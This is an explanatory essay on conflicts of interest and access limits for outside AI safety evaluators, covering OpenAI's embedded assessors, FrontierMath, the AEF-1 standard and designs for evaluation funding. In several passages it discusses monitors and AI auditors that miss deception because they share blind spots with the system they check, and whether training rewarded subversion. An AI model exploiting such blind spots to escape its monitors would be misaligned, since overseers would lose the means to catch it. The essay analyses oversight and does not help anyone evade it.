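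Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. If its most worrying discovery concerned such a model, the public would not hear of it from Transluce, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would, because it receives the complete report.

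Mowshowitz quotes the terms under which Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

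These terms protect Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence. Apollo could report that a safeguard failed and that OpenAI had removed the proof, but readers would have to trust Apollo without seeing that proof. This is still better than Apollo reporting nothing, but it makes Apollo's own interests matter more.

OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and repeats searches and experiments as it sees fit. Under a preliminary agreement, METR is also due to test OpenAI's monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the top that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Readers have reason to be wary of any report that the developer has seen in advance if it lacks such a statement.

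OpenAI has reasons for the limits. It published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often accept such delays, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. This is a good argument for a delay with an end date, but not for permanent secrecy about a flaw OpenAI has already fixed.

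An assessor who disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions needs someone to complain to. Transluce's staff start with their contact at OpenAI and can then go to OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee. They can also go directly to the committee, which Transluce describes as independent.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who co-founded Gray Swan with Hendrycks, became the committee's chair in 2024. A chair with a stake in that firm could hear complaints from its competitors. Kolter still chaired the committee in late 2025, but Transluce does not name the current chair in its announcement. An assessor should confirm who the chair is now, whether that person has a stake in a testing firm, and who would take over if the chair had to step aside.

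### The four assessors and the Forum's conditions

The table compares the four assessors against the letter's three conditions for independence. "Unknown" means that a reader would have to ask the assessor or OpenAI.

| Assessor | No ownership by a frontier developer | No other significant business with one | No payment that depends on findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | No developer among its named investors | Unknown; it sells Watcher and aims it at companies like OpenAI | Unknown |
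| Goodfire | Anthropic has invested; the size of its stake is unknown | Unknown; it sells the platform it is using at OpenAI | Unknown |
| METR | A non-profit, with no shareholders | None if its statement on funding is complete | None if its statement on funding is complete |
| Transluce | A non-profit, with no shareholders | Unknown whether developers pay for Docent | Takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot |

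METR and Transluce do best, although METR's result depends on its own statement. Apollo could well meet all three conditions, but nobody can confirm this without knowing its fee and whether OpenAI or another developer buys Watcher. The answer could also change, because a later sales contract would create a conflict that did not exist when Apollo's staff arrived.

Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence. A minority investment is not ownership, so Goodfire may well meet the first condition, but its work looks more like consulting. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of the work, which gives the main objective as monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". It matches the third function in the Frontier Model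 Forum's list, in which outsiders add expertise the developer lacks. That may make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than an independent report would, but it doesn't count as an outside check on OpenAI.

OpenAI's programme falls short of some of the letter's other conditions. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data, but Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The signatories would allow only time-limited redactions that protect certain interests, such as security and intellectual property. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", a much wider category, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models has no stated end.

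Three leaders of Transluce, including its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the letter in a personal capacity less than two months before Transluce announced these terms. They can reasonably prefer six weeks of limited access to none, and Transluce was open about the gap between the letter and the terms. Still, the gap shows how little bargaining power an evaluator has when the developer can say no. The signatories also wanted protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. That protection would give evaluators more bargaining power.

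Some of the signatories also stand to benefit from the conditions. Several run evaluation groups, and a ban on other significant business would exclude some of their largest potential competitors. Accenture, which Anthropic has engaged for embedded evaluation, would have trouble meeting this condition because it also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. The condition is still a good one, for the same reasons that led American legislators to restrict auditors' consulting after Enron.

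### The dispute over access

Critics objected to OpenAI's programme within days of the announcement. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She said the assessors had very narrow access, only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

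Apollo's staff can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is a serious restriction for an assessor, because the employee with the most worrying information may also be the one who least wants the company to know about the conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

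OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those most relevant to the safety claims being assessed.

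These are fair points about a first attempt. Access to unreleased models and training records is more than outside evaluators have usually had, and OpenAI has good reason to worry about leaks. But Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, before OpenAI had worked out what it could offer. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called this "an awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wanted to drop it quietly. Korbak may bear a grudge, since OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees that autumn, but he also knows better than most people how such investigations work.

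In early December the argument became a dispute between OpenAI and Apollo, one of its assessors. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI intended to give. Chen also accused Apollo of trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

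Meinke and Chen may have the same view of what Apollo can see now, but Meinke described this narrow access as the full scope, while Chen described it as the start. The agreement might settle which of them is right, but OpenAI's public description doesn't, because it uses the word "selected" for the models and training checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training) offered to Apollo, which could mean almost any number. OpenAI also offered training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.

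Nightingale said in a memo that Apollo got less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little to assess the claims it was assigned. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet Apollo's standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Before the pilot began, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

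Apollo Research has an interest in wider access. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published in September 2026, argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. These are good arguments, but Apollo was preparing to offer embedded evaluation when it made them.

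Even so, Apollo's complaint deserves some weight, because Apollo risked annoying a developer it depends on for access. An evaluator anxious to keep its client happy would have accepted the narrower assignment and reported on it without complaint. Apollo could speak up partly because OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and OpenAI deserves some credit for that.

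The restriction also limits what Apollo's eventual findings can show. If Apollo sees one part of one model's training and finds no sign that it rewarded subversion, the finding applies only to that part. It would not support the much broader claim in Apollo's assignment, that training did not encourage subversion. A careless press release could easily present the narrow finding as the broader claim.

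### Shared donors and former colleagues

The ties described so far connect an evaluator to the company it assesses. Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the whole group of evaluators. He examined the members of the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same names and donors behind many of them. As he describes it, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities create organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move between all three.

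Much of the money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing the risks of advanced AI. Bak-Coleman's main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. Hedley was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, and he also worked at a Georgetown University research centre with effective altruist funding and at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist donor organisation. He co-founded a forecasting institute that the movement funds.

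Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, and that people with money in them funded a charity that funded the inspectors. Few people would call those inspectors independent, even if all of them were honest. He also applies METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. He expects some people to object that a donor has moved shares into a charitable vehicle or that a former employee has sold theirs, and replies that his point is about the structure and whether the public can trust it, not anyone's intentions.

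Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that the ties exist, but not how much they matter. A diagram of connections shows a small grant from ten years ago with much the same line as a donation that pays half of this year's salaries. He made his diagram with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes. He also has his own view on AI risk, and dismisses the claim that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank".

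The objection to effective altruist ties combines concerns about money and belief. Under Bero and Grundy's distinction, only the money counts as a conflict of interest, and donors who fear AI may not want evaluators to be lenient. But a donor who owns shares in Anthropic, for example, would benefit if evaluators were lenient with Anthropic and strict with OpenAI. It is therefore useful to ask which donors have a stake in which companies, and how much of the evaluator's budget those donors supply.

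In November, METR published a report on how Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. According to NPR, the report prompted concern in the field. This is weak evidence of METR's independence. An evaluator protecting Anthropic might have withheld the report, but it also implied that Anthropic's models are very capable, which would please Anthropic's investors.

Defenders of these groups reply that few people outside this circle have the necessary skills. People who can look for deception in a partly trained model usually learned how at an AI company or a research group that these donors support. Excluding all of them would leave mostly people who don't know what to look for, or consultancies with business ties of their own.

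The reply explains the overlap but doesn't remove the conflict. It may also exaggerate the shortage. Computer scientists at Princeton, Cambridge, MIT and other universities signed the Forum's letter, and some of them could surely do this work. Most probably lack the access and the time for a four-month placement. Some also have funding from AI companies, so they would face the same questions about money.

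How much weight a reader should give the shared background depends on the kind of finding. If METR and Transluce separately counted how often a monitor caught a planted attack and got similar numbers, their common friends and donors would hardly matter. If both judged that a certain behaviour was an early sign of catastrophe, their agreement would be weaker evidence, because people with the same outlook may make the same mistake. The letter's signatories want developers to admit evaluators with different viewpoints and let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI's first group covers alignment and safeguards, subjects on which all four organisations already work.

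### Grading who controls the auditor

Calling an evaluator either independent or not hides most of these differences. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3 for who controls the auditor.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The people or AI system under review |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation, with the same bosses |
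| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company engages and pays |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, which appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access |

None of OpenAI's four assessors could get a 3, because OpenAI chose them and no outside body can force OpenAI to open its records. Transluce doesn't quite fit the description of a 2, since OpenAI engages it without paying it, so the scale is too coarse to separate Transluce from Goodfire. But the scale does show that an evaluator that refuses a fee is still only partly independent if the company chooses it and controls its access.

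Ghanem and Al-Bander use the same method to grade whether anyone could have altered the evidence without the auditor noticing. Ordinary logs that the AI provider controls score only 1, and much of what embedded assessors read will presumably be records of that kind. They also grade how much technology the auditor shares with the system it is auditing, which matters when the auditor is itself an AI model. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, since an auditor with an excellent mandate can still be fooled by forged records.

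An AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks may have the same blind spots. Suppose that each of them misses one fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one fault in 100. If they always miss the same faults, both will miss one in ten, and the second model adds nothing. For a correlation of ρ between the two models' misses, when each misses a share p of the faults, the formula is

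share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two auditors each miss 10% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same 5.5% of faults. Adding more auditors with the same correlation helps only a little, because any number of them together is worth no more than two independent auditors.

Choosing a model from another company helps, but perhaps less than a buyer would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families together gave about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges were rating text, not auditing, so the figure may not apply to audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal audit using a second agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. They calculated this figure from values they chose and did not measure it.

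Embedded assessors have far more transcripts than people can read. If an assessor uses an OpenAI model to search OpenAI's transcripts for deception, the model may overlook the same things that OpenAI's own monitors did. Transluce says it can use some of its own tools and tests, which may help, depending on the model inside them. A reader should ask which model searched the transcripts and how many of those it marked harmless were then read by a person. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rules, an auditor that won't name its model can score no higher than 1 for shared technology, however independent its owners are.

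## What disclosure of interests achieves

Some of an evaluator's ties are on public record, but readers depend on the evaluator to disclose the rest. Disclosure is an easy remedy to agree on because the evaluator can keep the fee, shares or access and only has to tell people about it. It also suits firms that want to be paid for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, and an evaluator paid by a developer can hardly promise to have no financial ties to it.

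### Who knew that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 and kept the problems secret so that developers couldn't train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25%. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The arrangement became widely known only in January, when an Epoch contractor complained about it in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

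Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that made up the core of the benchmark. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test, unlike its competitors.

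More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder repeats the post's claim that they did not know about OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. It also made them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by e-mail, so most seem to have assumed that nobody outside Epoch would see their work. Some commenters on the post thought that contributors had wanted to help warn the world about dangerous capabilities and would not have agreed to help a developer improve its models.

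Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing OpenAI's role until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later added that the contract never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two statements are compatible if the contract only barred Epoch from naming the sponsor. In that case, the contract does not explain why Epoch did not tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company.

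Besiroglu also offered two reassurances. The first was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit without training on the problems, by testing many small experimental models on them and keeping whatever changes raise the score.

The second reassurance was the holdout set, which he said OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch was still assembling that set, and Epoch's lead mathematician wrote that it had not yet independently confirmed o3's 25%. The mathematician believed the score was legitimate, and none of these exchanges showed that OpenAI had cheated. The damage was that for a month people had read the 25% as a score on a test that no developer had seen.

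Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they start work, and to disclose both publicly for each benchmark. These are the right facts, because a reader in December 2024 needed to know who had paid for the test and who could see the answers, and an acknowledgement of "support" made neither clear. Epoch did not say how much OpenAI had paid.

### What AEF-1 requires

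Evaluators now have a common standard for such disclosures. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Evaluators largely wrote the standard themselves. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page, and METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to the standard. Both were among the first to use it, along with SecureBio, according to the Forum's open letter. Evaluators know the work better than anyone else, but they also had some reason to avoid questions that would embarrass them.

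Two of the conditions deal directly with conflicts of interest. Under section 2.2, the company that provides the AI system must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under section 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific items then cover competitors' shareholdings, second jobs and similar matters. An evaluator with a conflict can therefore meet the standard by disclosing it, unless the provider controls the evaluator.

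Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. He imagines a man who leaves the AI company he co-founded, gives his shares to his sister and starts an evaluation firm with money from the charity of one of the company's investors. While he is evaluating his old company, it offers him a well-paid job, and he worries that a harsh report would lose him future evaluations. Bak-Coleman writes that none of the checklist's specific prompts would catch any of this.

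His objection about jobs is correct. The checklist question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the provider or a direct competitor, so someone who left the provider last month, has just finished a consulting contract there or is considering an offer can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman found that a METR report covering OpenAI credited a researcher who had recently left the company, a tie the checklist did not mention. A Transluce report on several models, including GPT-4o, had a co-author who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4o's system card. Neither tie proves bias, and both people had made theirs public elsewhere, but readers of the reports would have had to search for that information.

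He is partly right about competitors. Section 2.2 covers only control by the company under assessment, so Anthropic could control an evaluator of OpenAI's models without breaching it. But section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, would have to disclose Anthropic's investment under AEF-1 if Anthropic still holds it. Disclosure is probably enough for a small stake. Control by a competitor is more serious because the competitor could decide what the evaluator tests. The Forum could ban such control by adding a few words to section 2.2.

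The objection about relatives is also fair, since a sister's shares can be worth as much to a family as a husband's. Friendships are harder to deal with. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a building that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted. METR deserves credit for volunteering the information, but readers can't tell from a statement about "some staff" whether it applies to the people who wrote a given report. Naming everyone's friends would be intrusive, but an evaluator could keep people with close ties off the work and say that it has.

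Disclosure helps least with the conflict created by an evaluator's interest in future access. Almost every evaluator hopes to be invited back, so admitting this in almost every report would not help readers decide which reports to doubt. Disclosing whether the next evaluation is already under negotiation and whether the developer can cancel it would be more informative. The evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer, however, and only guaranteed access could remove it.

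The checklist has no specific question about what an evaluator's donors own. The evaluator may not know, but it could ask its largest donors and publish their answers.

The general wording of section 2.4 could cover nearly all of these cases, and an evaluator that read it broadly would disclose them. Bak-Coleman's criticism is strongest against an evaluator that does only what the checklist spells out, so specific questions are better. An honest person can easily overlook a duty to disclose whatever is "relevant", but someone who has a job offer and denies it when asked has made a false statement.

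### The job talks in METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out on 5 November 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, so the finding mattered to investors as well as to safety researchers.

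One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, but also disclosed the talks in the report. Bak-Coleman cites this as an example of the loophole in use. It does show that the question is too narrow, but METR disclosed more than the question required, and without that disclosure Bak-Coleman would have had much more trouble finding the example.

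METR's own rules are stricter than the checklist. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Staff write down the details of a conflict and how the person involved contributed to the assessment. They then apply the test Bak-Coleman quotes, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the work less.

Job talks seem likely to fail that test if the person helped reach the conclusions, but they would matter much less if the person only maintained software that others checked. Readers therefore need to know about both the talks and the person's role. METR could also have someone else repeat that person's part of the work, or take the person off it when the talks begin.

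METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a different kind of disclosure, about the limits on what METR could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the conclusions against the missing evidence, but they know that it is missing and roughly what it concerned.

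Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report under terms that look worse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to only minor changes. The public therefore saw more of what METR wrote in this review than in the later one, despite the harsher terms. The power to block publication is still more worrying, because outsiders would not learn that a blocked review existed.

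METR accepts no payment from the companies, but the companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers normally charge for use. METR uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. It is hard to judge whether METR's free tokens amount to dependence without knowing what they would have cost, so publishing their value would be useful.

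### What medical journals ask, and what AI reports omit

Scientific journals have closed several of these gaps. Bak-Coleman points out that PNAS, a general science journal, counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers 36 months and has a line for free equipment and materials, which would presumably include free tokens given to an evaluator. For panels that write treatment guidelines, the two main American heart associations count ties to any company whose product competes with one under discussion. A panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

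AI evaluators could adopt all of this fairly easily. But a rule about past interests doesn't clearly cover a job offer that someone hasn't accepted yet, so the form would also need a question about future interests. The heart associations' voting rule is the most useful part to copy, because it keeps an expert's knowledge available while reducing their influence on the result.

Journals depend mostly on authors to disclose their interests honestly. In 2018 José Baselga resigned as chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center after The New York Times and ProPublica reported that he had failed to disclose payments from drug companies in many articles. Reporters could check because American law makes those companies report payments to doctors, and the government publishes them. Nobody keeps a similar register of what AI developers pay evaluators, but a developer could list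 its own payments on its website.

AI evaluation reports used to disclose very little. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored how fully each report covered nine subjects, from 0 to 2 per subject. The lowest average, 0.15, was for "integrity", which includes how the evaluators were selected and paid. Only three reports gave any details of selection, conflicts or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human score for comparison, rather than the main evaluation team.

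All three reports came from developers, one from Cohere and two from Google. The reports by METR, Apollo and the British AISI all scored 0 for integrity. That does not mean these evaluators had serious conflicts, because the researchers scored only what each report covered, not how well the evaluators had behaved. One interviewee explained that report writers lack time or believe the technical details are enough to show quality.

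Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, and found that only eight required or recommended reporting on integrity. Their samples were small and their scoring was simple, and all the reports they studied predate AEF-1. METR's November 2026 report covers integrity clearly better than its earlier ones, but no later count shows whether evaluators in general have improved.

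### Does disclosure reduce bias?

Drug research has had disclosure rules for long enough to show what they do and don't achieve. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, combined evidence from 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (risk ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 independent studies had favourable conclusions, about 67 in 100 sponsored studies would be expected to.

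The evidence on side effects was too limited to show a difference in either direction. The sponsored studies also did no worse on the usual measures of sound method, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient received. The bias must therefore come from choices that those measures don't capture, such as testing a drug against a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. Part of the gap could also arise without bias, if companies pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising.

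The review depended on disclosure, because researchers can't compare sponsored studies with others without knowing who sponsored them. Disclosure let them measure the average bias across thousands of studies, but the bias persisted even though the sponsorship was often public. A doctor also can't use disclosure to decide which of two sponsored studies to believe.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, a 2005 paper by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, suggested that disclosure can make matters worse. In its experiment, students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Each student received a suggestion from an adviser, another participant who had seen the jar up close. The researchers paid some advisers more if the student's estimate was accurate and others more if it was high. They told some students how their adviser was paid.

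| How the adviser earned money | Average suggestion | Average estimate by the student |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 |
| From high estimates, undisclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| From high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

When the students knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, so the students ended up with higher estimates than if they had not known about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and that they may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

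Later studies limit this result. The advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid their conflict, but in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have one. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. This could be the main benefit of disclosure for AI evaluators. An evaluator who knows that a report will mention their job talks has a good reason to postpone either the talks or the evaluation.

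Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the people being advised could also have a biased adviser punished. Sah's later experiments suggest that professional norms matter too, since disclosure made advisers less biased when they believed their job was to put the client first. A vendor's marketing department has weaker norms of this kind than doctors do. Evaluators are probably somewhere in between, and their norms are still forming.

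Even expert readers don't adjust consistently for disclosed interests. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had funded the trial, even when the trial was rigorous. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which some reviewers saw the authors' conflict statements and others did not. The statements made almost no difference to their ratings.

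A reader of an AI safety report could make either mistake. How much to discount the report depends on how the evaluators did the work, which a list of payments doesn't reveal. Disclosure seems more useful to people with the time to investigate, as it was with FrontierMath. Once Epoch's critics knew who had the answers, they asked about the holdout set and learned that it wasn't ready. A casual reader who knew only that OpenAI had "supported" the benchmark would have had no reason to ask.

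### A statement for an invented vendor

Suppose a vendor called Quillgate publishes a report headlined "42% of AI agents leak customer data". A useful disclosure would give the details that an investigator would otherwise have to uncover.

> Quillgate sells a guardrail against the attacks in this report, and the guardrail brought in 85% of our revenue last year. We paid for the study, and our staff designed and ran it. We tested 120 agents at companies that had asked us for a sales demonstration, and 50 of the agents leaked data at least once in 100 attempts. We had already tested the same agents with two other sets of attacks, also with 100 attempts each, and 11 and 19 of them leaked data. We did not publish those results at the time. All three authors own Quillgate shares. One is discussing a job with a company whose agents we tested, and did not score that company's results. An investor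 who owns 12% of Quillgate also owns shares in two AI developers. A university researcher checked our counts against the test records for a fixed fee of $6,000. She worked for us as a consultant until eight months ago. She did not choose the attacks, and she may publish her own account without our approval. We did not test whether our guardrail would have stopped these leaks, or whether limiting the agents' access to customer data would have. Other researchers can get the attacks and the counts from us.

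A reader can conclude from this that 50 particular agents leaked data under sustained attack, but the headline is much broader. Companies that ask for a demonstration may be worried because their agents are unusually weak, or they may be unusually careful. A reader can't tell which from the statement, so the 42% could be too high or too low for agents in general.

The unpublished results are the most valuable disclosure. The same 120 agents had a leak rate of 9%, 16% or 42%, depending on the attacks, and Quillgate put the highest figure in its headline. It may have had a good reason, since real attackers also improve their methods. A company that expects only casual attackers should give more weight to the lower figures, once it has seen how the three sets of attacks differ.

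The researcher's check makes the counts fairly reliable, and her past consulting hardly weakens it, because anyone with the test records could repeat the count. Her check doesn't show that the attacks were realistic. The author's discussions about a job with a company also matter little here, because that author did not score that company.

Quillgate depends on the guardrail, so it has a reason to make the problem look large. Knowing this, readers can tell which choices to examine, but not how much to subtract from the 42%. The report also contains no evidence that the guardrail works. A company whose agent was among the 50 could remove the agent's access to customer records and ask Quillgate to run the same attacks again before deciding whether to buy anything.

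## Designing an evaluation that neither lab nor vendor can steer

Disclosing an evaluator's conflicts of interest doesn't remove them. Someone who commissions an evaluation, or drafts a law requiring one, can remove some in advance by deciding who selects the evaluator, who pays, what else the evaluator may sell, who sets the scope, who may publish, and who checks the work. One bad choice can make the others ineffective. For example, having a regulator choose the evaluator hardly matters if the developer can choose which version of the model the evaluator sees.

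Two papers from 2026 work through most of these choices. *Frontier AI Auditing* came out in January. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a plan for licensed outside bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria.

Both papers come from people with a stake in the subject. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company contributed to the first. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, an institute that campaigns for audits and has raised $7.5 million, partly from AI company employees, according to The Decoder. The second paper has two authors at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, and it recommends that evaluation cover many more companies. But both papers also recommend some rules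 that would cost evaluators money, and those recommendations deserve more trust.

### Who selects the evaluator, and who pays

How an evaluator is paid and who selects it should be decided together, because a developer that pays through a fund but picks the recipient can still reward a lenient evaluator.

| Who selects and pays | Main advantage | Main drawback | Who uses or proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
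| The developer does both | Quick, and needs no law | The evaluator has to keep the developer happy | Common practice |
| An independent fund assigns evaluators, using compulsory fees | The developer can't reward leniency with more work | Needs a law and a new institution | Kalkar and colleagues |
| A regulator orders a review at the company's expense | Can target a particular worry | The company sometimes appoints the reviewer | Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for financial firms |
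| A public institute does the testing | Needs no fee from the developer | Depends on a government's budget and priorities | Britain's AISI |
| An insurer pays | Loses money if the evaluator misses a risk it covers | Has little reason to look for harm it doesn't cover | *Frontier AI Auditing*, as one possibility |
| Business customers pay | They suffer when the product fails | Each has only a small stake and little access | *Frontier AI Auditing*, as one possibility |

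Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. A law would make developers pay fees into a common fund in advance, on a sliding scale. Licensed evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a work plan. The fund would reject bids with inadequate methods, expertise, security or staffing, and would compare prices only among the rest. If several evaluators qualified, it would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick the replacement. The fund would pay when the evaluator reached agreed milestones, whatever the findings.

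The Gujarat trial similarly combined a central fund with outside assignment, and auditors became much more truthful. The American precedents in the paper are less complete. Public companies pay fees that support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), set up after Enron, but still choose their own auditors. Drug companies have helped pay for government reviews of their products since 1992 and can't choose the reviewers, but the reviewers work from results of the companies' own trials.

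A voluntary fund is weaker because the companies can stop contributing. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, through a trust that Meta can't revoke. The trust started with $130 million for six years, and board members have contracts with the trust, not Meta. That protects them from dismissal over an unwelcome ruling, but the Board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust.

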